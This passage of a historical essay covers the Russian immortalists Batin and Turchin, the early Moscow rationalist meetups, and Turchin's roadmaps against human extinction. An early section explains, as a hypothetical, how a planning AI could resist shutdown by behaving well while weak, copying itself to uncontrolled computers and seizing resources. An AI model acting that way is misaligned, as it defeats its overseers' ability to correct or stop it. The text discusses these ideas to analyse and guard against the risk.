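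Ageing is a good test of the definition. Batin thinks death from old age is the worst harm, and complains that most people have grown up to "side with death". A robot programmed with his view would have to treat everyone for ageing, including people who refused, while one programmed with the common view would let them all die. This disagreement is about ethics, so better programming can't settle it.

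Giving the machine a harmless task instead of a moral law doesn't solve the problem either. Batin and Turchin imagine an AI told to compute pi, whose digits never end. Each further digit takes more memory and computing time, and a superintelligence that kept looking for both would eventually turn the Earth, and everyone on it, into computing equipment. In Bostrom's similar example, the machine was solving a mathematical problem that it might have finished. The pi machine's makers could tell it to stop after a trillion digits, but it might then go on building computers to recheck that every digit was correct.

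The danger in the book's example comes from giving an endless goal to a machine that can plan about the whole world. Ordinary programs compute pi without hurting anyone. In 2011 Alexander Yee and Shigeru Kondo computed ten trillion digits on a home-built computer, using a program that couldn't plan anything outside the calculation. The run took about a year, and the only problems were hard disk failures.

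The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had examined that combination in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a system good at planning will tend to adopt certain intermediate goals, almost regardless of its final one, unless its designers take special care. The pi machine shows how this works:

- Better software finds digits faster, so the machine has a reason to improve itself.
- If somebody gave it another goal, it would compute fewer digits, so it has a reason to keep the goal it has.
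- It can't compute anything while it is off, so it has a reason to protect itself.
- More matter and energy mean more digits, so it has a reason to take as much of both as it can.

The argument depends on the machine trying to get as much of something as possible, for as long as possible. The four reasons would be much weaker for a system that had a limited job and gave no weight to anything that happened afterwards. In 2012 nobody knew which kind of system people would build.

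### "Switch it off" and "a mind will be kind"

Batin and Turchin then answer two objections that newcomers often raise. The first is that people could simply switch off a misbehaving AI. By Omohundro's reasoning, a machine that plans better than its makers would see the switch as an obstacle. It could behave well while it was weak, copy itself to computers its makers didn't control, and act only when switching off the original would no longer stop it. People might also come to depend on it. If an AI ran hospitals and power stations, people would die if it were switched off, so whoever had to decide would hesitate.

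One possible solution is to design the machine to have no preference about being switched off. Stuart Armstrong, at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, had described a mathematical version of this in 2010. It compensates the machine, in terms of its own goal, for exactly what it loses when somebody intervenes, so that it gains nothing by resisting. But such a machine also has no reason to keep the switch working. The objection therefore has some merit, but it describes a property that engineers would have to build in, and nobody had shown how to do so reliably.

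The other objection is that a great mind would naturally be kind. Yudkowsky had addressed this in the chapter that Turchin translated. People expect other minds to resemble their own because every mind they have known was human, or at least animal. Human kindness developed among creatures that raised helpless children and depended on their neighbours, and a machine designed for another purpose has no such history. If intelligence is the power to reach goals, then more of it makes a machine that computes pi better at computing pi, but gives it no reason to prefer another goal.

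Some philosophers would disagree, because they believe there are moral truths that any sufficiently rational being would discover, as it would discover truths of arithmetic. Even if they are right, the machine might not act on what it found, just as a person can know that a cigarette is bad for them and still light it. They would need a further argument to show that a machine that knew what was right would stop computing pi.

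Most of this reasoning comes from Yudkowsky and Omohundro. Yudkowsky warned against expecting an AI to have a human character or human common sense. The institute he co-founded had also campaigned against Asimov's laws in 2004, when the film *I, Robot* came out. Omohundro gave reasons to expect such a machine to defend itself and take over resources.

By December 2026, AI systems were helping programmers build newer AI systems, an early and partial form of the self-improvement that Batin and Turchin forecast. AI had not brought physical immortality or a global catastrophe, and about three quarters of the century remained.

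### Merging people into one intelligence

Batin and Turchin would prefer people to merge into a single intelligence, which would make a separate superhuman machine unnecessary. Nobody would have to write down human values for a superintelligence made of people, because its members would already have them. Merging would also avoid the case that worried Bostrom, in which one person's mind moves into a computer and leaves the rest of humanity behind.

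The merger would have been extremely hard to carry out. In 2012 a paralysed woman in an American trial used a brain implant to steer a robotic arm and drink her coffee, a remarkable result at the time. Joining the thoughts of two people, let alone seven billion, was far beyond what any laboratory could do. Turchin himself had translated Yudkowsky's argument that engineers could build an AI sooner than they could upgrade a brain. If Yudkowsky was right, the dangerous AI would arrive while the merger was still being planned.

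An immortalist has another reason to hesitate about merging, because physical immortality is promised to individuals who each want to go on living. If a thousand people merged into one mind that lasted a million years, it isn't obvious that any of them would have survived. They might all feel that they had, or there might be one new being with a thousand sets of memories. Their values could also conflict. Some would want to live forever and others wouldn't, so the merged mind would have to overrule somebody, just as a robot with a fixed definition of harm would.

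### Biotechnology first

In the chapter on risks, Batin and Turchin put biotechnology ahead of AI and call it the most mature and most serious of the dangerous technologies. In 2002, Bostrom had ranked an engineered germ fifth among his "bangs", one place below badly programmed superintelligence. The change made sense, because superintelligence was still hypothetical while biologists had already made and altered dangerous viruses in the lab. In 2002, scientists in New York State announced that they had made a working polio virus from DNA they ordered by post. In 2011, two other teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

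However, a germ that kills many people need not kill everyone. Infections tend to spread unevenly, some people resist them, and people on remote islands can close their ports. An engineered disease would have to overcome all of these barriers to cause extinction. "Most serious" therefore seems to describe biotechnology best in the near future, and AI over the rest of the century.

Biotechnology was also awkward for Batin and Turchin because their hopes of extending life depended on it. Gene therapy, one of the more likely ways of slowing ageing, often uses altered viruses to carry new genes into cells. A ban on engineering viruses would protect people from dangerous ones but also make it harder to treat ageing.

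Batin and Turchin cite estimates of the overall danger by Rees, Bostrom and Leslie. They give Bostrom's figure a limit of 200 years, which is not in his 2002 paper. The three estimates cover very different periods, though they look fairly similar when printed together. If the danger stayed constant from year to year, they would compare as follows.

| Estimate | Risk in one century | Risk in 500 years |
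|---|---|---|
| Rees: 50% in a century | 50% | 97% |
| Bostrom: at least 25% in 200 years | at least 13% | at least 51% |
| Leslie: 30% in 500 years | 7% | 30% |

By this calculation, Rees was about seven times as pessimistic as Leslie about the present century. But Leslie was estimating the risk of extinction, while Rees was estimating the risk that civilisation would collapse, which some people could survive. The danger is also unlikely to stay constant. Batin and Turchin themselves think it is concentrated in the period when people develop AI, and that it could fall steeply afterwards if things go well.

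The same arithmetic shows why an immortalist should care about catastrophe. Take someone who never ages, never has an accident, and can die only in a disaster that kills everyone. At a constant risk of 50 per cent a century, that person would live another 144 years on average. At Leslie's rate, the average would be about 1,400 years. Curing ageing would be a great gain in either case, but how much longer people then lived would depend on how well they had dealt with the risk of catastrophe.

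### Lines of defence and their side effects

Batin and Turchin set out their remedies in a table of successive lines of defence and list the risk each one brings. Awareness comes first, since people won't pay to prevent something they have never heard of. But publicising a danger also informs anyone who would like to cause it, and can lead people to decide that the end is coming anyway and stop planning for the future.

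Next is a "super-UN", a world body with real power over dangerous technology. The existing United Nations couldn't do this, because any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against itself, and those five have some of the most advanced laboratories. A body that could inspect and close a laboratory in any country wouldn't be subject to that veto. But it would also be strong enough to rule the world, and Bostrom had counted a permanent global dictatorship among the existential disasters. Even if a world authority meant well, its mistakes would affect every country at once.

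There are also three "shields" against particular technologies. Turchin probably came across the terms at the Lifeboat Foundation, which has programmes with the same three names. A bio-shield would detect new diseases early and produce vaccines and drugs quickly. In 2004 the United States passed the Project BioShield Act, which provided 5.6 billion dollars for such medicines. But researchers who prepare for new germs have to study and sometimes make them, and germs can escape from laboratories.

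A nano-shield would guard against tiny machines that build copies of themselves from whatever they find. It would need similar machines all over the world, and a fault could make them attack what they were meant to protect, much as an immune system can attack its own body. Bostrom pointed out that the weapon would probably be easier to build than the shield, which would leave a dangerous period when only the weapon exists.

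An AI-shield has the worst side risk. To stop every dangerous AI, it would need to be more capable than any of them, or at least reach their level first. Its builders would therefore have to solve the whole problem of Asimov's laws and the pi machine before switching it on. Solving it would give them a Friendly AI, but if they failed, the shield itself would cause a catastrophe.

The last two lines are for when prevention fails. Batin and Turchin call refuges "global plan B" and space settlements "global plan C". In Turchin's later Plans A to D, Plan C is instead to leave records of humanity for whoever comes after. A refuge can make a catastrophe slightly more likely, because leaders who expect to survive a war have less reason to avoid one, and their enemies may see shelter-building as preparation for an attack. Space settlements are also dangerous because, as the astronomers Carl Sagan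 and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994, any technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

Listing the side risks was one of the better ideas in the book, because a defence is worth having only if it removes more danger than it adds. Suppose a shield cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If the shield has a separate 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe itself, the total risk is about 7 per cent, which is still lower than without it. If that chance is 6 per cent, the total rises to nearly 11 per cent and the shield makes people less safe. Nobody had measured any of these quantities for a nano-shield or a super-UN, so readers could use the table to see what to worry about, but not to decide which defences to build.

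A series of defences may also be weaker than it looks. If five defences each fail half the time, independently of one another, all five fail together only about 3 per cent of the time. But a hostile superintelligence might talk its way past the super-UN, defeat the shields, and reach the refuges and space settlements. Against it, five defences might protect people little better than one. They would work much better against a disease, which can't search for people in hiding.

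### A world that AI runs

Batin and Turchin describe a future in which AI runs the world and nobody dies or goes short of anything, only a few pages from their warnings. AI could produce either this future or a catastrophe, depending on its goals. As a campaigner, Batin also had good reason to show readers what they stood to gain. He wanted to make them angry about death, and a book that only frightened them about technology might have turned them against the research he was trying to fund.

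The hopeful picture assumes solutions to problems that the chapter on AI treats as unsolved. An AI that abolished death would have to know what counts as harm, including whether to treat a person who wanted to grow old. An AI that ended material want would have to decide what people need and how much of the Earth to use in providing it. The picture also seems to conflict with the preference for merging, because if people had become a single intelligence, there would be no separate AI to look after them.

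If people in this world could overrule the AI, they might also start wars or build a worse machine, so its protection would be incomplete. If they couldn't, any mistake in its goals would last as long as the AI did. Throughout history people have outlived bad rulers, but they couldn't outlive an immortal government, however long they lived.

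## The first Moscow meetups, 2011 to 2015

On 2 July 2011, about a year after Turchin went to work for Batin's foundation, some fifteen readers of LessWrong held their first Moscow meeting in a building of the Institute of Physics and Technology. If the guards stopped them, they were to say they had come for the seminar of Batin, very probably the immortalist Mikhail Batin. In *Meetup* (2011), the event notice and the comments under it, a participant reports that they discussed what rationality means and whether it is rational to choose immortality. The participant thought the main result was that people interested in rationality and in "AI friendliness" had found each other.

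### From a sandwich shop to Yandex

Vyacheslav Matyukhin, later a founder of Kocherga, joined the group in January 2013. In his 2018 history of the group, *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, he lists Turchin and an organiser who used the name Yuu among those who ran meetings in 2011 and 2012.

Yuu dated the group's start to May 2012 and remembered only five people at the first meeting, which suggests that most of the fifteen from the previous summer had stopped coming. They met in a Subway restaurant and made plans. In September Yuu started using an online form to collect details of possible members, and new people began to come, though Yuu wasn't sure the form was the reason. Yuu also told everyone that they had enough theories to discuss and should start practising. Eight to ten people came to each meeting that autumn. By March 2013, when Yuu described the group to LessWrong's English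 readers, meetings that year had averaged thirteen people, and seventeen had come to the latest one.

Matyukhin worked at Yandex, Russia's main search company, and got the group a room in its Moscow office. Attendance rose to thirty or forty by mid-2014, and sometimes reached fifty. *Moscow meet up* (2014) lists two parallel streams for one meeting that June, one with a talk on "alternative transhumanism" and the other with a discussion of "rational lighting". By May 2015 Yandex's security staff wanted Matyukhin to meet each visitor in person, so he gave out his mobile number and asked people not to be late, according to his notice *Moscow* (2015).

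At the end of 2014, some key members left. Matyukhin attributes this to "some drama" and doesn't explain further. It also ended the group's first serious attempt at a workshop like those of the Center for Applied Rationality. Meetings at Yandex continued, and Matyukhin and a member called Pion began planning a permanent place, which became Kocherga.

### What people did for five hours

The group met every two weeks, usually on a Sunday afternoon. *Moscow Meetup* (2014) gives the plan for the 14 September meeting, which ran from two o'clock until at least seven. It began with a talk on the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, who studies why people fail to do what they have decided to do. One of his remedies is the "implementation intention", a plan that ties an action to a cue, such as "when I have poured my coffee, I will open the report". After a calibration exercise, members debated in the Karl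 Popper format, in which two teams argue for and against a set statement and question each other. They then played games and ate pizza.

Other meetings covered cognitive behavioural therapy, drugs that are supposed to improve thinking, happiness, genetics and a book about making decisions. Much of this was self-help, though with more psychology than most self-help. Standards varied, and the October programme, also titled *Moscow Meetup* (2014), included the Rorschach inkblot test, which many psychologists distrust, and a talk on why space and time don't exist.

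The organisers often repeated one exercise because it needed no preparation. They put people in pairs, where one person named a belief of their own that they wanted to examine, and the two discussed it for a fixed time. Matyukhin thought people could repeat this almost without limit and still learn something.

Yuu also adapted "tabooing", a LessWrong exercise in which people discuss a subject without using one of its key words. In Yuu's version, the organiser takes a paragraph or two from a news article, preferably on a controversial subject, and highlights the words that obscure its meaning. Participants read the text aloud, replacing the highlighted words. For example, they would have to replace "extremist" with a description of what the person did.

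### A calibration session, step by step

People are well calibrated if the things they are 90 per cent sure of are true about 90 per cent of the time. Yuu's exercise tests this with two sets of ten questions, and anyone with a list of facts can run it.

1. Ask ten questions with numerical answers, such as the wingspan of the latest Boeing 737. For each one, everybody writes down a low figure and a high figure, far enough apart that they are 90 per cent sure the answer lies between them.
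2. Read out the answers. A well-calibrated person should have caught about nine of them. Someone who caught seven is probably making the ranges too narrow.
3. Read out ten statements. Everybody marks each one true or false and writes down how sure they are, from 50 per cent (a pure guess) to 100 per cent.
4. Everybody averages their ten percentages and compares the result with the share they got right. An answer at 50 per cent counts as half right.
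5. Teach one technique for doing better, then repeat with new questions.

In Yuu's example of the fourth step, a player's percentages average 73. The player gets six answers right and three wrong, and one pure guess counts as half, for a score of 6.5 out of ten, or 65 per cent. Yuu considered this close enough to that average.

The most useful of the techniques is the "equivalent bet". A player who has written that the wingspan is between 25 and 35 metres, for example, imagines a choice between two games with the same prize. In the first, they win if the true figure is inside their range. In the second, a computer picks a random number between 0 and 1, and they win if it is below 0.9. Players who prefer the second game are less than 90 per cent confident in their range and should widen it, while those who prefer the first can narrow it. The wingspan is nearly 36 metres, so the player in this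 example should have given a wider range.

Yuu also recommended starting with an absurdly wide range and cutting away the values that are clearly impossible. People who start from a single best guess tend to stay too close to it.

Everyone in the group did better on the true-or-false questions than on the ranges. Yuu concluded that people find it harder to build a range for a given level of confidence than to say how confident they are in an answer. That may be right, but a reader on LessWrong pointed out that ten questions is very few. A player whose ranges contain the answer 70 per cent of the time on average will still get nine or ten out of ten about once in seven attempts, by luck. The reader's own group used twenty to thirty questions.

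Comparing averages can also hide mistakes. Imagine a player who is 60 per cent sure of five answers and gets them all right, then 80 per cent sure of five others and gets only two right. The player's average confidence and score are both 70 per cent, even though they did worse when they felt surer. Sorting the answers by confidence before counting them would show this, but it takes many more questions.

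### Fallacymania and its relatives

The group's best-known invention was Fallacymania, a party game about bad arguments. The programme for 8 June 2014 included a game called "Guess the incorrect argument", perhaps an early version, and *Moscow meet up* (2014) lists Fallacymania by name two weeks later. Matyukhin credited the rules to two members, Yuri and Alexander. Alexander was Aleksandr Popov, who posted on LessWrong as Alexander230.

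By April 2015 the game had attracted interest abroad. In *Bias*, Valadarsky (2015) told LessWrong's Tel Aviv group about a meeting with the Moscow organisers and proposed adapting the game. Within a week Popov had translated the rules into English. In that version, each player had a numbered list of fallacies, cards or a phone supplied random numbers, and a stopwatch limited each round. Popov advised having a game master who didn't play. Players could add a "zero" to the list, which meant answering without any fallacy.

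The version the group later published in *Fallacymania* is for three to twenty players. Debaters hold cards that name fallacies, the other players try to identify the fallacy they are hearing, and players use a second pack of cards to count the guesses. One source for the list of fallacies was a LessWrong essay on the "noncentral fallacy", which means applying a word to something that technically fits it but lacks what makes people react to the word. For example, someone might call Martin Luther King a criminal because he broke laws, although people think badly of criminals because of theft and violence.

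Valadarsky worried that players might learn bad habits of thought, though he believed good design could prevent this. The opposite danger is that players get used to arguments that usually contain a deliberate fallacy, and start hearing fallacies in sound ones. The zero is a neat answer to this because it lets players decide that nothing is wrong with an argument. Nobody seems to have checked whether players argued any better afterwards.

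*Custom games that involve skills related to rationality* describes other games that members made later. In Tower of Chaos, players try to discover a secret rule by placing people on a Twister mat, a plastic sheet with coloured spots. A player who suspects that the rule is "both hands on red" learns little from another person with both hands on red, and more from moving one hand to blue to see whether the position still passes. The game rewards trying to disprove a guess, a habit most people have to learn because they look for confirmation first.

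### Betting with pasta

The organisers also wanted members to bet on their beliefs. They tried several times to run a prediction market, in which people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so a share's price reflects how likely traders think the event is. Members soon lost interest each time. All the trading went through one shared whiteboard, and a few dozen people who mostly listened to talks probably didn't trade enough to make the prices informative.

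The group replaced the market with "yudcoins", a currency for bets between two people, evidently named after Yudkowsky. Matyukhin assured his readers that this wasn't a cult. Someone who thinks a statement is 75 per cent likely to be true should be willing to stake up to three coins to win one, and if they hesitate, they are less sure than they said. At those odds they would break even over many bets, losing three coins a quarter of the time and winning one coin the rest of the time.

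At first the organisers used a different cheap item as currency at every meeting, such as pasta tubes, buttons or rubber bands. This presumably stopped people from bringing a supply from home, but it also made each evening's winnings worthless by the next meeting, so people had little reason to bet carefully. After Kocherga opened, the organisers printed cards instead.

### LessWrong.ru and the translations

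According to Yuu, few members spoke English well enough to attend a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality, so the group depended on translations. LessWrong.ru, the Russian site for these translations, already existed in May 2012, when attendees discussed it at Yuu's first meeting.

Finding people to check the translations was hard. In *Native Russian speakers wanted for proofreading*, a translator named Nickolai, who wrote from an address at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked native speakers for about forty minutes of their time. He kept the title of the text secret so that neither it nor other people's opinions would influence anyone's decision to help. Four days later he had one volunteer. He tried again in *Native Russian speakers wanted (for proofreading LW texts, again)*, asking for an hour or two.

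By August 2018 volunteers had put a few hundred texts on the site, some from the Sequences and others from sources such as the blog Slate Star Codex. Matyukhin puts its traffic at 800 visitors a day. There was also a wiki of more than a hundred articles, and 13,000 people followed the group's page on VK, the Russian social network. The largest meeting at Yandex had drawn only about fifty people, so most Russian readers of LessWrong read the material without joining the group.

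*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* also came out in Russian, and was popular enough that by August 2018 a crowdfunding campaign had raised 70,000 dollars towards printing it. On the English site's *More Info* page, Yudkowsky tells readers who want to know everything his hero knows to read the Sequences next. It is not known how many people in Moscow went from the novel to the Sequences.

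### How much of it was about AI

AI came up at the first meeting in 2011 but was rarely on the programme afterwards. Of ten full agendas from between April 2013 and June 2015, only the last includes a talk on the subject, and together they have more on happiness and cognitive behavioural therapy than on AI. The group held some fifty or sixty meetings in that time, so there may well have been other such talks, and people surely discussed AI informally.

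The programme for the Moscow meetup on 4 January 2015 included a talk on I. J. Good's "device of imaginary results", a way for people to find out what they already believe. The talk was about his work in statistics rather than the intelligence explosion, which he was the first to describe. Suppose someone can't say how unlikely they think telepathy is. They imagine a person guessing coin tosses and ask how many correct guesses in a row would make them think telepathy was as likely as luck. If the answer is ten, they must have started with odds of about a thousand to one against telepathy, because luck alone produces ten correct guesses once in 1,024 tries.

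Turchin gave the one talk on AI. On 14 June 2015 he presented his roadmap of possible AI scenarios, "both friendly and unfriendly" (*Moscow*, 2015). It was the only talk that day because most people at the previous meeting had wanted fewer lectures and more activities. This talk and his part in organising the early meetings make Turchin the clearest personal link between the Russian writers on extinction and the Moscow rationalists. He may not have had much influence on the group, since Yuu, Matyukhin and Popov organised its main activities.

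Translators did more for the subject. Volunteers produced a Russian version of Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us*, a short book on the dangers of AI, and *Russian native speakers wanted as editors (translating “Smarter Than Us”)* is an appeal for editors. Some members also cared a great deal about AI risk. Matyukhin recalled that when the group tried to start an effective altruism team in 2016, those who thought AI safety was the only cause that mattered mostly wanted to study mathematics and computer science, and eventually leave Russia for a job at a place like Yudkowsky's institute.

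## The roadmap against human extinction, 2015 to 2018

The chart of AI scenarios that Turchin showed the Moscow group in June 2015 was one of a series. By mid-October he had posted at least nine of these "roadmaps" on LessWrong, on subjects ranging from the Doomsday argument to ways of slowing ageing. Each was meant to include every known idea about its subject. He spent about 200 hours collecting some fifty ideas for another chart, on how to survive the end of the universe. He had noticed that charts drew more interest than plain text with similar content. The two most directly about extinction are a chart of the dangers and a chart of the remedies, which he turned into an academic article in 2018.

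### A periodic table of disasters

Turchin soon listed about a hundred ways humanity might die out, though he thought some weren't really dangerous. Because a long list can't show what its author has forgotten, he sorted the dangers by their basic mechanism and the period of history in which they could happen, and compared the result to the periodic table. When the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by weight and behaviour, he left gaps in his table and predicted that chemists would find elements to fill them. Within twenty years they had found three.

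A small grid shows how this might work for disasters. The row is "things that spread by copying themselves", and the columns are past, present and future. Natural plague goes in the first cell and an engineered virus in the second. The third is empty, and someone trying to fill it may think of tiny self-copying machines or a self-copying computer program.

The gaps in Mendeleev's table were informative because its rows and columns reflected real properties of atoms. Turchin chose his own rows, and took his columns from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that technology will grow exponentially and produce "super technologies" around the middle of the century. An empty cell in his grid may therefore only mean that nothing belongs there. The grid can also lack a whole row, which leaves no blank cell to notice. One reader pointed out that voluntary extinction was missing, and complained that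 the chart mixed extinction with lesser evils such as fascism and the collapse of civilisation. Turchin replied that the lesser evils make extinction more likely, and promised to move them to a separate line at the bottom for "second level risks".

He also used charts to extend other people's classifications. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had sorted proposals for dealing with dangerous AI into social, external and internal constraints. *AGI Safety Solutions Map* began as an illustration of their survey, but Turchin added three more categories, including one for using AI to create a safe AI. A reader commenting on *Immortality Roadmap* pointed out that search engines and blind people have difficulty with words stored as a picture. Turchin directed the reader to the PDF and promised a copy in Google Docs.

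### Fifty dollars an idea

In *Roadmap*, Turchin (2015) offered LessWrong readers 50 dollars for each way of preventing extinction that was not already in his chart. He set aside 500 dollars for prizes and kept the contest open until the end of the year. An idea had to be new, rational and consistent with modern science, and he was the only judge.

Turchin was generous with prizes. One reader won a prize for suggesting that he replace "robust" with "resilient", because a robust system carries on unchanged under stress while a resilient one survives by changing how it works. He also offered prizes for proposals to make the food supply more secure, teach children about extinction from the age of five, and obstruct dangerous research with safety rules and paperwork. Another reader wanted a global army to execute anyone who caused a worldwide disaster, together with their families. Turchin answered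 that the culprits and their families would die in the disaster anyway, so anyone who ignored that prospect would ignore the punishment too. But the proposal gave him the idea of an international law that would punish people for raising the risk of extinction and reward them for lowering it, and he awarded a prize for that.

He rejected a plan to breed geniuses because it might take 200 or 300 years. He thought it better to find clever students and pay them to work on the problem now. He also rejected buying up the world's uranium, because people can extract more from sea water, and moving Mars into a warmer orbit, because that would itself require dangerous technology.

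Turchin had soon spent twice his budget, using money he had earned selling art. He wanted every good idea on the chart, but had begun to have mixed feelings because he was paying for them. Twice the budget comes to 20 prizes, which fits the 2018 article, where he counts around 100 ideas evaluated and 21 added from the public. According to *A Map* (2015), publication had also helped with other charts, nearly doubling the amount of information in them.

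One reader admitted that he had posted twice without reading the plan in full. He had looked up global catastrophic risk on Wikipedia, thought of his own remedies, and only then checked the chart, which didn't include the first several. He thought other people's suggestions stayed close to what the chart already showed, and he doubted that Turchin was getting great improvements this way. If he was right, it would be better to ask people for ideas before showing them the chart.

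### Plans A to D

The 2018 article *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* includes a simplified version of the chart. The rows are plans, and Turchin orders them by where each would interrupt a catastrophe. The idea of a Plan B that starts when Plan A fails comes from fields such as nuclear safety engineering.

- Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe.
- Plan B is to survive it.
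- Plan C is to leave records of humanity, in case a later civilisation finds them and can bring people back.
- Plan D holds ideas that are very unlikely to work.
- "Bad plans" would make a catastrophe more likely.

The columns are stages in which people first study the risks, then raise money and support, then use existing technology, and finally use technology that doesn't exist yet. Simple measures such as bans and video surveillance cost less and can start soon, so they protect people for longer, though only against some dangers. Advanced measures could end most risks but may bring new ones. The text adds a fifth stage, in which the chance of a global catastrophe is almost zero. Turchin calls this "indestructibility" and cites Kononov for the word.

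| Plan | Research | Preparation | Existing technology | Future technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: international cooperation | Risk modelling | Social support | Super-UN | High-tech shields |
| A1: decentralised monitoring | Changed values | Improved humans | Social changes | Decentralised control |
| A2: beneficial superintelligence | Promotion of AI safety | Theory of AI alignment | Slowing other builders of strong AI | Strong AI becomes a global superintelligence |
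| A2: world government by force | | | War to unify the planet | Global surveillance |
| A3: lowering risks | | Quarantine | Specific remedies for specific risks | Faster technology |
| B1: resilience | Food stockpiles | More sustainable civilisation | Tougher human bodies | Miniature or virtual people |
| B2: space | Space station | Moon and Mars | Solar system | Travel between stars |
| B3: refuges | Bunkers | Military submarines | Purpose-built submarines | Refuges built with nanotechnology |
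| C: records | Long-lasting disks | Time capsule on the Moon | Memorials in space | Tiny robots in space |

The row for a world government by force is blank under research and preparation, and few people would want a contest to fill those cells. Other cells seem to be filled only because the grid had room, since food stockpiles and bunkers aren't research.

Plan A1 is peaceful. In its centralised form, countries would start with joint research, then agree on laws, then create an authority with real powers, and finally build "active shields", which Turchin compares to an immune system. He thinks this works best against familiar dangers, and says governments already do it in the American search for asteroids and the international response to Ebola. Because governments are slower to adapt to new dangers, he prefers the decentralised form for those, in which citizens, professions and organisations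 watch one another. He credits the best-known version to the writer David Brin, whose "transparent society" lets everybody see what everybody else is doing. Its weakness is that nobody can force a secretive or sovereign actor to cooperate.

Plan A2 is for one power to take over the world. That power might be a Friendly AI, as Yudkowsky hoped, or a totalitarian government that wins a world war. Turchin says he is not advocating the second and lists it only because it is possible. *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (Turchin, 2017), the full chart, marks it "(bad plan?)". He thinks the AI would have to be a military AI at some stage and work at the first attempt, which he considers very unlikely, but he also thinks a global superintelligence would give the most stable protection in the long run.

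Plan A3 collects measures that don't require a world power, including quarantine, separate remedies for separate risks, and "differential technological development", Bostrom's term for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. The full chart also lists "Create AI soon", again with a question mark, for those who want to get through the dangerous period as fast as possible.

Plan D, the strangest row of the chart, includes living interesting lives so that whoever is running the universe as a simulation doesn't switch it off. It also includes using the Doomsday argument to prevent a disaster. In this scheme, which Bostrom devised, a world government firmly resolves to create a great many more people if the disaster begins. If it did happen, people alive today would then be improbably early humans, so the argument implies that it probably won't. Most people would take this conclusion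 as evidence against the argument.

The bad plans include depopulation, a deliberate return to simpler technology, and "mind-shields", brain implants that would stop dangerous thoughts. Others are to prevent research on extinction, on the grounds that it only makes matters worse, and to start partying now and think positively.

Turchin's main rule is to prepare every plan at once but carry them out in order. Nobody can start building a refuge on the day prevention fails. His own climate example shows that the rule can be hard to follow, because a backup can weaken the plan it is meant to support. Plan A against global warming is to cut carbon emissions, Plan B is to remove carbon from the air, for instance by fertilising the oceans, and Plan C is an emergency measure such as dimming sunlight with particles. Plan B may be much easier than Plan A, because cutting emissions needs nearly every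 country to agree. But he notes that if governments went ahead with Plan B, people would stop trying to cut emissions.

### The case for watching everyone

Turchin describes a man-made catastrophe as the combination of a dangerous technology and a dangerous actor. The actor may be a terrorist with a virus, or an AI programmer who overestimates his control over what he has made. Preventing it means keeping the technology and the actor apart, which gets harder as technology becomes cheaper and more people can use it.

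Suppose that every laboratory able to make a deadly virus has a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 0.1 per cent a year with a hundred such laboratories, and 63 per cent with 100,000. To keep the risk at 0.1 per cent, each of the 100,000 laboratories would have to be about a thousand times safer. Every country would have to enforce this, because dangerous work would move to any country that didn't.

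Turchin concludes from this that all versions of Plan A lead to almost the same result, a worldwide system of control that combines surveillance with some form of AI. They differ mainly in whether the system is built around a superintelligence, a simpler AI connected to a vast number of sensors, or a network of many AIs. His conclusion is too broad, because he says the measures in A3 need no global control, though he regards them as auxiliary. His reasoning does apply to A1 and A2.

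A reader in the 2015 thread thought the need to control the world was "extremely dangerous". Turchin had wondered whether a system for preventing catastrophe could do without a centre, as Bitcoin does without a central bank. In such a system, local police could watch for terrorists, local health authorities for disease, and scientists for trouble in their own fields. But he also gave the counterexample of a rogue state that builds a doomsday machine to blackmail everyone else. The reader agreed that this was the difficulty. Bitcoin checks payments by cryptography, but a system for preventing catastrophe has to stop people from doing things, which the reader thought would need a central power.

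Surveillance would also produce errors. Turchin asks how anyone could tell a scientist working on a safe virus, such as one used in gene therapy, from one working on a dangerous flu. If a system screened a million researchers, ten of them dangerous, and caught 99 per cent of the dangerous ones while wrongly accusing 1 per cent of the rest, it would flag about 10,000 innocent people along with the ten. Each person flagged would have roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, and the authorities would have to investigate them all or start ignoring the alarms.

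The larger danger is what a government might do with such a system. Turchin recalls Bostrom's worry about a permanent dictatorship, and adds that such a government would have nobody to correct its errors. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that the field will recommend remedies that do more harm than good, and finds many historical precedents. Turchin replies that institutions overuse force when they can't see far ahead, and that if they could predict dangers earlier, they could act earlier and more gently. But better prediction requires more data about people, so reducing force this way would mean more surveillance. He also mentions that a society might become wise enough about the consequences of new technology not to need invasive control.

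### Musk's plans and Turchin's own

Turchin knew of only one other comprehensive plan, which he had to piece together from Elon Musk's projects. Plan A was to make AI safe through OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found, connect human brains to computers through his company Neuralink, and deal with global warming through electric cars and solar power. Plan B was a colony of a million people on Mars. A small Plan C was a disk of data about humanity, carried on the first Falcon Heavy rocket, which Musk's company SpaceX launched in February 2018. Turchin liked that the projects shared money and technology.

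He was less sure that they were the right projects. Bostrom had doubted that openness was the best route to safe AI, because it might also help careless builders, and he had similar doubts about augmenting humans. A Mars colony would be very expensive and fragile, and would protect people from only a few dangers. Turchin thought the disk would be more secure on the Moon, where another civilisation would be more likely to find it.

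Turchin's own Plan A starts with public awareness, which he hopes will lead to cooperation between governments and to decentralised monitoring. A "super-UN" based on world democracy would follow, and would later acquire an "AI Nanny", a term he takes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. His version is a narrow system that can't improve itself, built for surveillance and for predicting dangers. It avoids relying on a Friendly AI that has to work the first time, but it would have to stay ahead of anyone secretly building something stronger, without becoming a superintelligence. It also assumes a democratic world government, which he considers very hard to create without a war.

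For Plan B he prefers nuclear submarines, remote islands and bunkers to Mars, because they are cheap and need no new technology. Later, self-replicating robots could explore the solar system and make parts of it habitable. Such robots resemble the machines that a nano-shield is supposed to guard against, so this part of Plan B would add to the dangers that Plan A has to address. For Plan C he would bury engraved disks near the Moon's poles.

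### Plans that changed places

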